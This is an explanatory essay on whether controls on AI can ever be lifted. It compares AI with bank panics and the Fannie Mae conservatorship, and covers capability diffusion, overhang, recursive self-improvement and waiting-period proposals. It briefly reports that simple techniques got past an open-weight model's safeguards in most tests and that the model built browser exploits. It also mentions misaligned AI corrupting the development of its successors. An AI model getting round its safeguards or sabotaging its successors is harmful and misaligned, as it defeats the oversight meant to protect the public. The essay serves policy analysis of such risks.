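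The economic historians Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore give the bank holiday less credit, arguing that the economy turned when Roosevelt's commitment to inflationary policies became clear. Silber replies that the Dow Jones index rose by more than 15% on 15 March, when the stock exchange reopened. That rise isn't conclusive, because investors may have been anticipating other policies by then. The return of cash is better evidence for the guarantee. A weaker dollar would have reduced the value of banknotes and deposits alike, so it gave people little reason to exchange one for the other.

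The US bank closure of March 1933 lasted about a week. The government could reopen the banks quickly because it had put a guarantee in place, and it has never withdrawn that kind of protection. Federal deposit insurance began on 1 January 1934 with a limit of $2,500 per account, and it still exists with a much higher limit.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Some emergency controls have remained in place for many years after the panic ended. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies, chartered by Congress, that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payments to investors. In September 2008, as their losses grew, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) put them into conservatorship, which gave it the powers of their managers, boards and shareholders. *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart* (Lockhart 2008) presented conservatorship as a way to return the companies to normal business,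 with the agency running them "until they are stabilized". Donald Layton, a former chief executive of Freddie Mac, recalls that the Treasury Secretary publicly called it a "time out", and thinks that nobody then expected it to last so long (Layton 2023, *The GSE Conservatorships*).

FHFA (2008) said in a set of questions and answers that its director would end a conservatorship after finding that the plan to make the company safe and solvent had succeeded, but it gave no time frame. FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships* says the agency first focused on reducing losses and stabilising the market, then turned to longer-term issues once the companies were profitable again. An earlier version, *History of Fannie Mae Freddie Conservatorships*, archived in 2020, called long-term conservatorship unsustainable but said the agency planned to continue until Congress decided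 the companies' future. Ending the conservatorships had come to depend on what kind of mortgage market the country wanted rather than on whether the companies had recovered.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are still in conservatorship after more than 18 years. Fannie Mae's *2Q 2026 Multifamily Earnings Highlights* (2026) reports a 34th consecutive quarterly profit and a net worth of $116.5 billion. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) reported on 20 October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to tackle the ownership structure in "the next year, the year after". *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) reported in November that the effort to take the companies out of government control had collapsed.

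Profits and calm markets haven't shown whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can do without government support, partly because the Treasury was backing the companies at the time. Investors who trust Fannie Mae's guarantees today may be trusting the government, much as infections may be falling only because of a lockdown. A penalty rate on emergency loans partly avoids this problem, because borrowers leave the programme one by one and find out whether private lenders will lend to them. Nobody has designed a comparable way for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to leave gradually.

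### What is left of the comparison

Bank panics end partly on their own and partly because someone intervenes. In 1907 the price of cash drew money back, but bankers had to take measures that gave this time to happen. In 1933 the runs stopped after the government made a guarantee that people believed. A run can also end because the bank has nothing left to pay out. Officials can usually tell when a panic has subsided, because cash returns to banks, the premium on safe money shrinks and borrowers stop using expensive emergency loans. These signs don't prove that the banks could manage without public support.

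A credible guarantee can also remove the danger in a pure panic, because the danger is the withdrawals themselves and the guarantee stops people from withdrawing. AI safeguards cannot do this because they leave the AI capability in place.

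## Why AI capability stays once it has been reached

An AI capability depends on a trained model, the knowledge of how to train one, and the chips to run it. Using the model doesn't use up any of these.

An AI model is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Every copy works as well as the original. The knowledge of how to build models is in papers, code and researchers' heads. Chips wear out, but they last for years.

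Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can use the model without knowing how to train it. Someone who loses the weights can rebuild the model if they have the knowledge, the training data and enough chips. To take a capability away from its holder, a government would therefore have to remove either the chips or both the weights and the means to retrain the model.

### How capability spreads

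Researchers publish methods, which lets others reproduce their results. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Through distillation, a follower can train a model on the outputs of a leader's model without having its weights or knowing its methods. Thieves can also copy weights or unpublished methods. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that distillation and theft could let China erase much or all of the American lead "overnight", and that the leading companies aren't on track to secure themselves against a state.

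In one recent case, a capability that a company had restricted became openly available within about five months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company expected others to catch up, so it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The Chinese company Zhipu AI then released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

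Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but other evidence supports its concern. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived them from security patches that had not yet reached users. The restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but it didn't stop the capability from spreading.

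Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Epoch AI compares scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) relies on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes the best open-weight model on a given day and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored as high.

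| Comparison | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, average | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

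The true lags may be longer. Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score with private models before releasing anything. Developers can also train on public benchmark questions, which raises a model's score more than its ability. Even so, if developers carry on as they do now, a capability that only one company offers today will probably appear within a year in a model that anyone can download.

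If the leaders stopped, followers could still catch up with the last models the leaders had built. More people would then have the same highest level of capability. The halt would limit how far followers could go beyond that level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect slower American progress to slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

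### The falling cost of a given capability

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months). More recent models fit the pattern. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and it scores 126 on the general index. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took a fifth as many operations and scores 146, which is 20 points higher. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart. Some of the saving may come from distillation, which lets a developer benefit from computing that somebody else paid for.

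Capable models are also getting cheaper to use. In September 2026 Mozilla found an open-weight model that scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30% of the price.

The falling need for computing power also weakens any restriction that doesn't cover every chip. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns that computing power that escapes a restriction becomes steadily more potent as algorithms improve, at least for people with access to the best algorithms.

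### What a halt leaves in place

If every developer stopped research tomorrow, existing models would still work, and people might use them more. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers. A company that had been using half its computing power for research could then run twice as many copies. People also keep finding new uses for a model after its release by giving it better tools or instructions.

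A halt to AI development can't make GLM-5.3 any less able to attack a browser. It prevents the further danger from models that developers would otherwise have built, and gives people time to strengthen their protection.

### Whether research would restart faster

Chips and ideas may also build up during a pause, so that capability jumps when the pause ends. Researchers call this build-up an overhang. Suppose the computing power available to developers grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which quarterly additions have grown since 2024 according to Bogaart and colleagues. After a two-year pause, a developer would have about six times as much. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, each chip would also be eight times as effective. The first training run after the pause could then have about 50 times the effective computing power of the last one before it. Without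 the pause, developers would have made the same gain in smaller steps, and people could have adapted to each one.

Alternatively, research might resume at its old speed, in which case a two-year pause would delay everything by two years. History gives more support to this view. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that an outside event had held back and that then caught up because its inputs had improved in the meantime. It found no good example.

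The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the war had diverted industry, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers had access to them, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it never quite returned to its pre-war trend. Progress in fibre-optic cables also stalled and then caught up, but it stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, not because of a ban.

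AI Impacts offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. During a long ban, investors move their money and students choose other careers. Chipmakers would also sell fewer AI chips, so chips would improve more slowly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that a pause interrupts feedback loops that speed up progress, so a full catch-up is less realistic.

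These explanations apply better to a broad ban on AI than to a pause on research alone. Under the pause that Lifland and colleagues describe, companies would keep selling access to their models, so they would still have revenue, engineers and a reason to buy chips. They could move those chips back to research on the day the pause ended. Few researchers would change careers over a six-month pause. An overhang therefore looks more likely after a narrow pause than the historical record suggests, although a full catch-up is still doubtful.

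If chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, how the pause ends matters as much as when. Carlsmith worries about a sudden release of progress into a society that hasn't adapted to it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses don't give people the most time at the critical levels of capability, and proposes adjustable limits on the computing power used for AI research. A government that had already imposed a pause could reduce the sudden jump in capability by lifting the pause in stages.

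### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two older and very common families of methods.

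The companies explain that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but now some people know about them. Deleting the AI models wouldn't erase that knowledge, because researchers at both companies have the findings and have reported them to the US government.

The companies also can't count on being the only ones to know. They point out that American labs aren't the only research labs, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument suits companies that want to continue their research, but it is supported by two of them having found weaknesses separately. It is less clear how soon a third group could do the same, since both companies were using models that nobody else had.

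Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Secrecy may delay others, but they know from the announcement that there is something to find.

The lasting fix is to replace the vulnerable cryptography with post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers and which use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. On 2 December the National Security Agency had already told operators of America's most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" the change. British officials confirmed the discovery but, like the companies, saw no immediate threat.

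The move to new standards increases the margin of safety, P − C, by raising protection (P) without changing capability (C). Once nobody relies on the old methods, knowing how to break them is of little use. A capability can therefore last for ever while most of the danger from it disappears, provided that people remove what it could be used against. Officials can track this progress by counting the systems that still need to change.

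Some of the damage can't be repaired, because new encryption standards can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could read later if they learned how to break the encryption. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Attacks may also improve, so Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judges an organisation's readiness by how easily it can swap one algorithm for another, rather than by its faith in any single one.

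Cryptography is also an unusually favourable case, because a replacement was ready before the companies announced the weaknesses. If an AI system helped someone design a dangerous virus, people couldn't replace their immune systems the way they can replace an algorithm.

### How a capability could be lost

A company can withdraw a model, lock up its weights or delete them. Withdrawal cuts off customers at once, but the company keeps the capability. Deleting the weights eliminates the model if no copies exist elsewhere, but a company that kept its staff, data and chips could train an equivalent one, probably for less than the first one cost. Nobody can delete every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

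Computing power would shrink as chips aged if manufacturers stopped replacing them, but at present the amount they add each quarter doubles about every nine months. Governments could also switch chips off. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so these two countries could shut down most of it.

A loss of chips would affect some uses of AI much more than others. A criminal needs little computing power to attack a browser with GLM-5.3, but a company that uses thousands of AI agents for research needs a great deal and would have to slow down or stop without it. Automated AI research, which acceleration warnings are about, is therefore easier to reverse than many kinds of misuse.

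Skill can disappear too, because experts know things they have never written down. The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, after production ended and most of the experts left. When it needed more, engineers took years to work out the process again, partly because the original workers hadn't realised that an impurity in one ingredient was essential. A long halt to AI research could also scatter teams. The loss might be smaller in AI, because much of the know-how is in code, and the AI models that now write most of that code would still exist after the halt.

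The leading companies could lose a capability until they rebuilt their teams, computing power and model. If the original developer deleted a model's weights, a state that had stolen a copy and had its own chips would keep the capability, as would a criminal who had downloaded the model. A government that wants to roll back a capability has its best chance while only one or two companies have it. Judging by how quickly competitors have caught up recently, that period lasts months rather than years.

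## How AI-driven research compounds and whether it could slow by itself

Developers keep the capabilities they have reached, but they may not continue to reach new ones at the same speed. Better AI systems can do more research, which speeds up progress, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make, which slows it down. If the second effect were stronger, a warning about acceleration could stop applying without anyone acting on it.

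### The feedback model

Economists describe the balance between these effects with an equation from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power thanks to better algorithms, code and training methods. (In the epidemic model, S stood for susceptible people.) The growth rate of software, g, is

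g = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

where E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, growth halves each time software doubles, unless effort rises.

A fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues point to computer chips, farming and drug development, where keeping the same rate of progress has taken more and more research.

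Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in step with S. Putting S in place of E gives

g = c × S^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

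When λ = 1 and β is 0.5, software's growth rate has doubled by the time software has quadrupled (4^0.5 = 2), but if β is 1.5, the rate has halved by then (4^(−0.5) = 1/2). The table assumes a starting rate that would double software in a year if it held, and gives later growth rates as multiples of that rate.

| Software level (S) | Growth rate if β = 0.5 | Month reached | Growth rate if β = 1.5 | Month reached |
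|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 17 | 0.5 | 35 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 22 | 0.35 | 63 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 26 | 0.25 | 104 |

Even in the slowing case, software never stops improving. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but S still reaches 16 in under nine years. Software would plateau only because of something the equation leaves out, such as a limit on how good software can be.

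In the accelerating case, the equation makes S infinite after about 35 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He thinks such an equation could describe the early part of an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, perhaps many orders of magnitude higher.

The assumption that research effort rises in step with software is also open to question. It is reasonable if better software makes models cheaper to run. But if better software makes them more capable, measuring effort means deciding how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, which Chan, Winter and colleagues concede is unclear.

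### Estimates of the returns to research

The main estimates of r come from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration after full automation. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes a slowdown, because it lies entirely above 1.

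Earlier work by Erdil and colleagues suggests the same conclusion but has the same weakness. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a return of about 1.25 for software, taken from that work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two other fields are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

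The uncertainty in these estimates greatly affects how fast software would improve. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan, Winter and colleagues find that nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If λ were the same but r were 0.73, each doubling would take about 1.44 times as long as the last, and nine would take almost 22 years. The intervals for two of the three subfields are compatible with both outcomes.

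Estimates of r based on historical data could also be wrong. Developers were buying far more computing power every year while they improved their software, so some of the progress that researchers credit to ideas may have depended on the extra computing power. That would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the estimates too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way.

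*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses a simpler equation, in which capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level. This corresponds to r = 1 and gives steady exponential growth. Lermen describes the assumptions as conservative, but most of the intervals for r above extend well below 1. He also acknowledges that the equation assumes AI researchers can overcome bottlenecks.

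### How much AI speeds up research today

These estimates describe what would happen after full automation, which companies have not reached. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI can do much more of the work without speeding up research overall by as much. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the IFP report that compared the conflicting benchmarks, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find good evidence of rapid automation but only limited evidence that it is accelerating AI capabilities. They think even full automation might only keep the present trend going.

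Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more people or chips. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's general index, and find that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, research productivity has to roughly double over those 4.5 points, which means rising about 15% per point. Their rough estimate of the actual rise is 9% per point, or about 50% over 4.5 points, which is below that threshold.

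On this estimate, AI is speeding up research but the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration. The result is fragile because it depends on the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. If the return were 1.5, the threshold would fall to about 10%, just above their estimate. They also think the feedback has been strengthening. In a note for METR (2026), two of them list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find none overwhelming.

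*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured more directly how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which is part of what researchers call research taste. It uses eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and training language models. The model under test proposes each experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the results to propose the next one. Because the coding agent is the same in every run, differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

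Each run had up to 40 hours of computing time on one AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then tested 20 models released since 2023, with six runs per task. A model that matches the best human score with half the computing time has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

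Another measure from the same experiment shows no acceleration. The quality of a model's final result, compared with the expert's, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold because scores often improve slowly late in a run, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 submissions for original ideas and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. Real research rarely has a clear score, so the headline figure may overstate what the models could do in a company.

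TasteVal also gives models the problem to solve, whereas researchers have to choose one, and models seem weaker at that. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human research communities went on to study, and found that the agents fell well short. They often found the right general direction but not the specific approach. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. AI systems that already choose experiments efficiently may therefore still depend on people to decide what is worth investigating.

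### Computing power and slow experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If a company adds AI researchers without adding chips, the new researchers may have ideas they can't test.

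Whitfill and Wu studied this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude from the limited data that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, but researchers can also predict a good deal about large models from small ones. Choosing experiments better would help too, because a researcher who chooses twice as well needs half the computing time.

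In the feedback model, a shortage of chips can slow growth even in the accelerating case, with β = 0.5. If the company has enough chips for its AI researchers' experiments only until software reaches level 4, E stays at 4 after that, however many researchers the company could run. Growth peaks at twice its starting rate, falls back to the starting rate when software reaches 16, and drops to half the starting rate at 64.

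Training time can also limit the pace of progress. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a company can't use the new model for research until it is ready. Ord calls the time each round of the loop takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below three months, developers get at most four rounds a year. Each round may still bring a larger gain than the last, so progress can be very fast, but it can't become infinite as it does in the equation. Ord expects the most explosive period to end when developers can no longer shorten the loop. They might postpone that point by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

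Tasks that AI can't do would limit the speed-up further. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would be only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. It describes several possible futures, including one with this limit and another in which people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain essential even if progress is rapid.

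Cunningham and colleagues consider temporary "growth spurts" likely, because AI will improve some parts of model development more than others. If a program uses chips at 50% of their potential, for example, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. Progress would surge while AI made such improvements, then slow once they ran out.

Better AI can lift some of these limits by bringing companies more revenue and investment, which they can spend on chips and data. This loop is slower than the one through software because chips and data centres take time to build.

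### Could a warning about acceleration expire?

A serious objection to the claim that AI warnings have no natural end point is that AI research could slow down. A warning that research is speeding up would then no longer be true. Officials would have issued it because of the pace of research, so they could withdraw it for the same reason, without waiting for better safeguards or a system of verification.

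In the feedback model, research slows as it uses up easy ideas, much as an epidemic slows as it uses up susceptible people. The computational and physical limits that Chan, Winter and colleagues expect would eventually push r below 1. In that sense, acceleration is more certain to end naturally than a bank panic is.

Suppose officials issue a warning whenever software grows at more than 1.5 times its old rate. In the example with too few chips, growth passes that threshold after about 12 months, when software is at level 2.25, and falls back below it after about 23 months. The warning would end after less than a year without anyone doing anything to end it.

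By then, however, software would have reached level 7.1, more than three times the level at which the warning began. Developers keep everything they have built when research slows, whereas fewer people are infectious once an epidemic wave recedes. If the danger comes from what AI systems can do, it may be greater at the end of the warning than at the start. Protective measures have a better chance of catching up once capability grows more slowly, but the slowdown does not show that they have.

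This reply shows that a slowdown in research wouldn't justify lifting every control, but not that every control should stay. Some controls exist because research is moving fast, and a lasting slowdown would remove the reason for them. A government could then end a temporary halt that it had ordered to interrupt a runaway loop. If it had made companies move computing power away from research to slow development, it could let them move it back. It could also ask for reports every year instead of every two months.

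Controls based on how capable AI is would have to stay even if progress slowed. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes several protective measures for companies whose research is accelerating, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model and monitoring to prevent misaligned AI from corrupting the development of its successors. A stolen model is just as dangerous if its successor takes longer to arrive, and an AI system can corrupt slow research as well as fast research.

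Forethought also suggests a speed limit, which companies would set according to how fast they can safely improve their models. If a company may improve its software at up to 1.5 times the old rate and progress falls to the old rate, the limit stays in place but no longer restricts the company. A central bank's penalty rate works similarly, since it costs nothing to banks that can borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Officials would gain little by abolishing such a limit, and it would take effect again if research sped up.

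During a complete halt to AI research, nobody can observe whether the research would have slowed by itself, because the halt holds it back either way. Officials have the same difficulty when infections fall during a lockdown, since they cannot observe whether infections would have fallen without it.

### Telling a lull from a plateau

A slowdown justifies lifting controls only if it lasts. In the example with too few chips, growth has returned to its starting rate by month 35, a year after the warning expired. Suppose the company then quadruples the computing power available for experiments. All the AI researchers that had been waiting for chips can now work, so effort rises from 4 to 16 and growth jumps to four times its starting rate. Officials who had assumed the slowdown would last would then face faster growth than any recorded during the warning.

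Forethought wants companies to act when they make three years' worth of normal software progress in 18 months, partly because a shorter burst might be a fluke. For a company that usually halves the computing power it needs for training each year, this means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. Officials could require an equally long slowdown before lifting a control, which would make them less likely to mistake a few disappointing models for a lasting change. But a chip shortage can last longer than 18 months and still end suddenly, so progress could speed up again after the control is lifted.

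Whether progress appears to be accelerating can also depend on how it is measured. On TasteVal, the same models over the same period show a sharp acceleration in the computing time they save but none in the quality of their final results. A government could therefore cite the computing time saved to justify keeping its controls, or the quality of results to justify ending them.

Experts may not agree even when they have the same data. Toner and colleagues found no consensus at the CSET workshop on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau, and each side could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a basic weakness, while those who expected fast progress saw poor software tools that they thought developers would soon replace. Likewise, if AI automates a growing share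 of research tasks, this may show that the rest will follow, or only that developers started with the tasks easiest to define and check.

Officials would do better to investigate why research has slowed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If more computing power would make a large difference, the slowdown will probably end when new chips arrive. If neither would help much, ideas have probably become harder to find, and the slowdown is more likely to last. But managers' guesses are weak evidence, and their companies have an interest in the answer.

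Company records could help show why growth has fallen. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think companies could fairly easily track how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and how much of their research budget goes on computing rather than people. If growth falls while all of these inputs are rising, returns have probably declined. If it falls because a company has moved chips from research to serving customers, it can recover as soon as the company moves them back. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures.

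Without such records, outsiders might mistake secrecy for a slowdown. Toner and colleagues point out that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if the model gives it an advantage in research. Scores on public benchmarks would then level off while research inside the company kept accelerating.

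## What remains when a fixed waiting period expires

Officials can set an end date for a control on AI even when they can't observe the danger receding. A date is easy to write into law, needs no interpretation, and limits how long a government can misuse the control. But the date may arrive before protections have improved, so someone still has to judge then whether it is safe to lift the control.

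### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted developers to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't stop quickly.

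No major developer paused, and no government imposed a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next flagship model, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. We therefore can't know what would have happened on the last day of a pause. But the letter asked for "at least 6 months", so if developers had stopped until late September and the protocols were only half finished, supporters could have asked for more time. Opponents could have answered that the six months were up.

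### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He instead proposes legislation to slow development. Under the proposal, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

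Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and complains that Amodei won't adopt a longer one unless competitors do too.

The wait for any one model ends after a fixed number of days, but the rule still applies to every later model. A government that adopted the rule would still have to decide when to repeal it.

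Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. The January date is therefore conditional, though Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the condition.

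A legislature would have to settle several details before making a waiting period law. Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The waiting period would start then, and until it ended the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

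Wang would let developers keep training during the wait. If they had to stop, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused ideas would pile up.

### How much time the proposals would buy

Most of the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model themselves. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead estimated the effect of capping the share of a company's computing power that it may use for capabilities research.

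| Control | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
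| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The figures agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because they share a model or a research group. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might try to advance in steps too small to count. Wang would prevent this by comparing each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so that small steps add up.

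The pretraining delay has such a small effect because research continues. When the training run starts, the company can use whatever its researchers learned in the extra six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

The forecast milestone dates are much less certain than the table suggests. In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model and varied how quickly AI systems get better at judging whether a gain on a test has real value. In the adapted model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 if this skill improves slowly and in June 2027 if it improves quickly. This 20-month gap is about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait.

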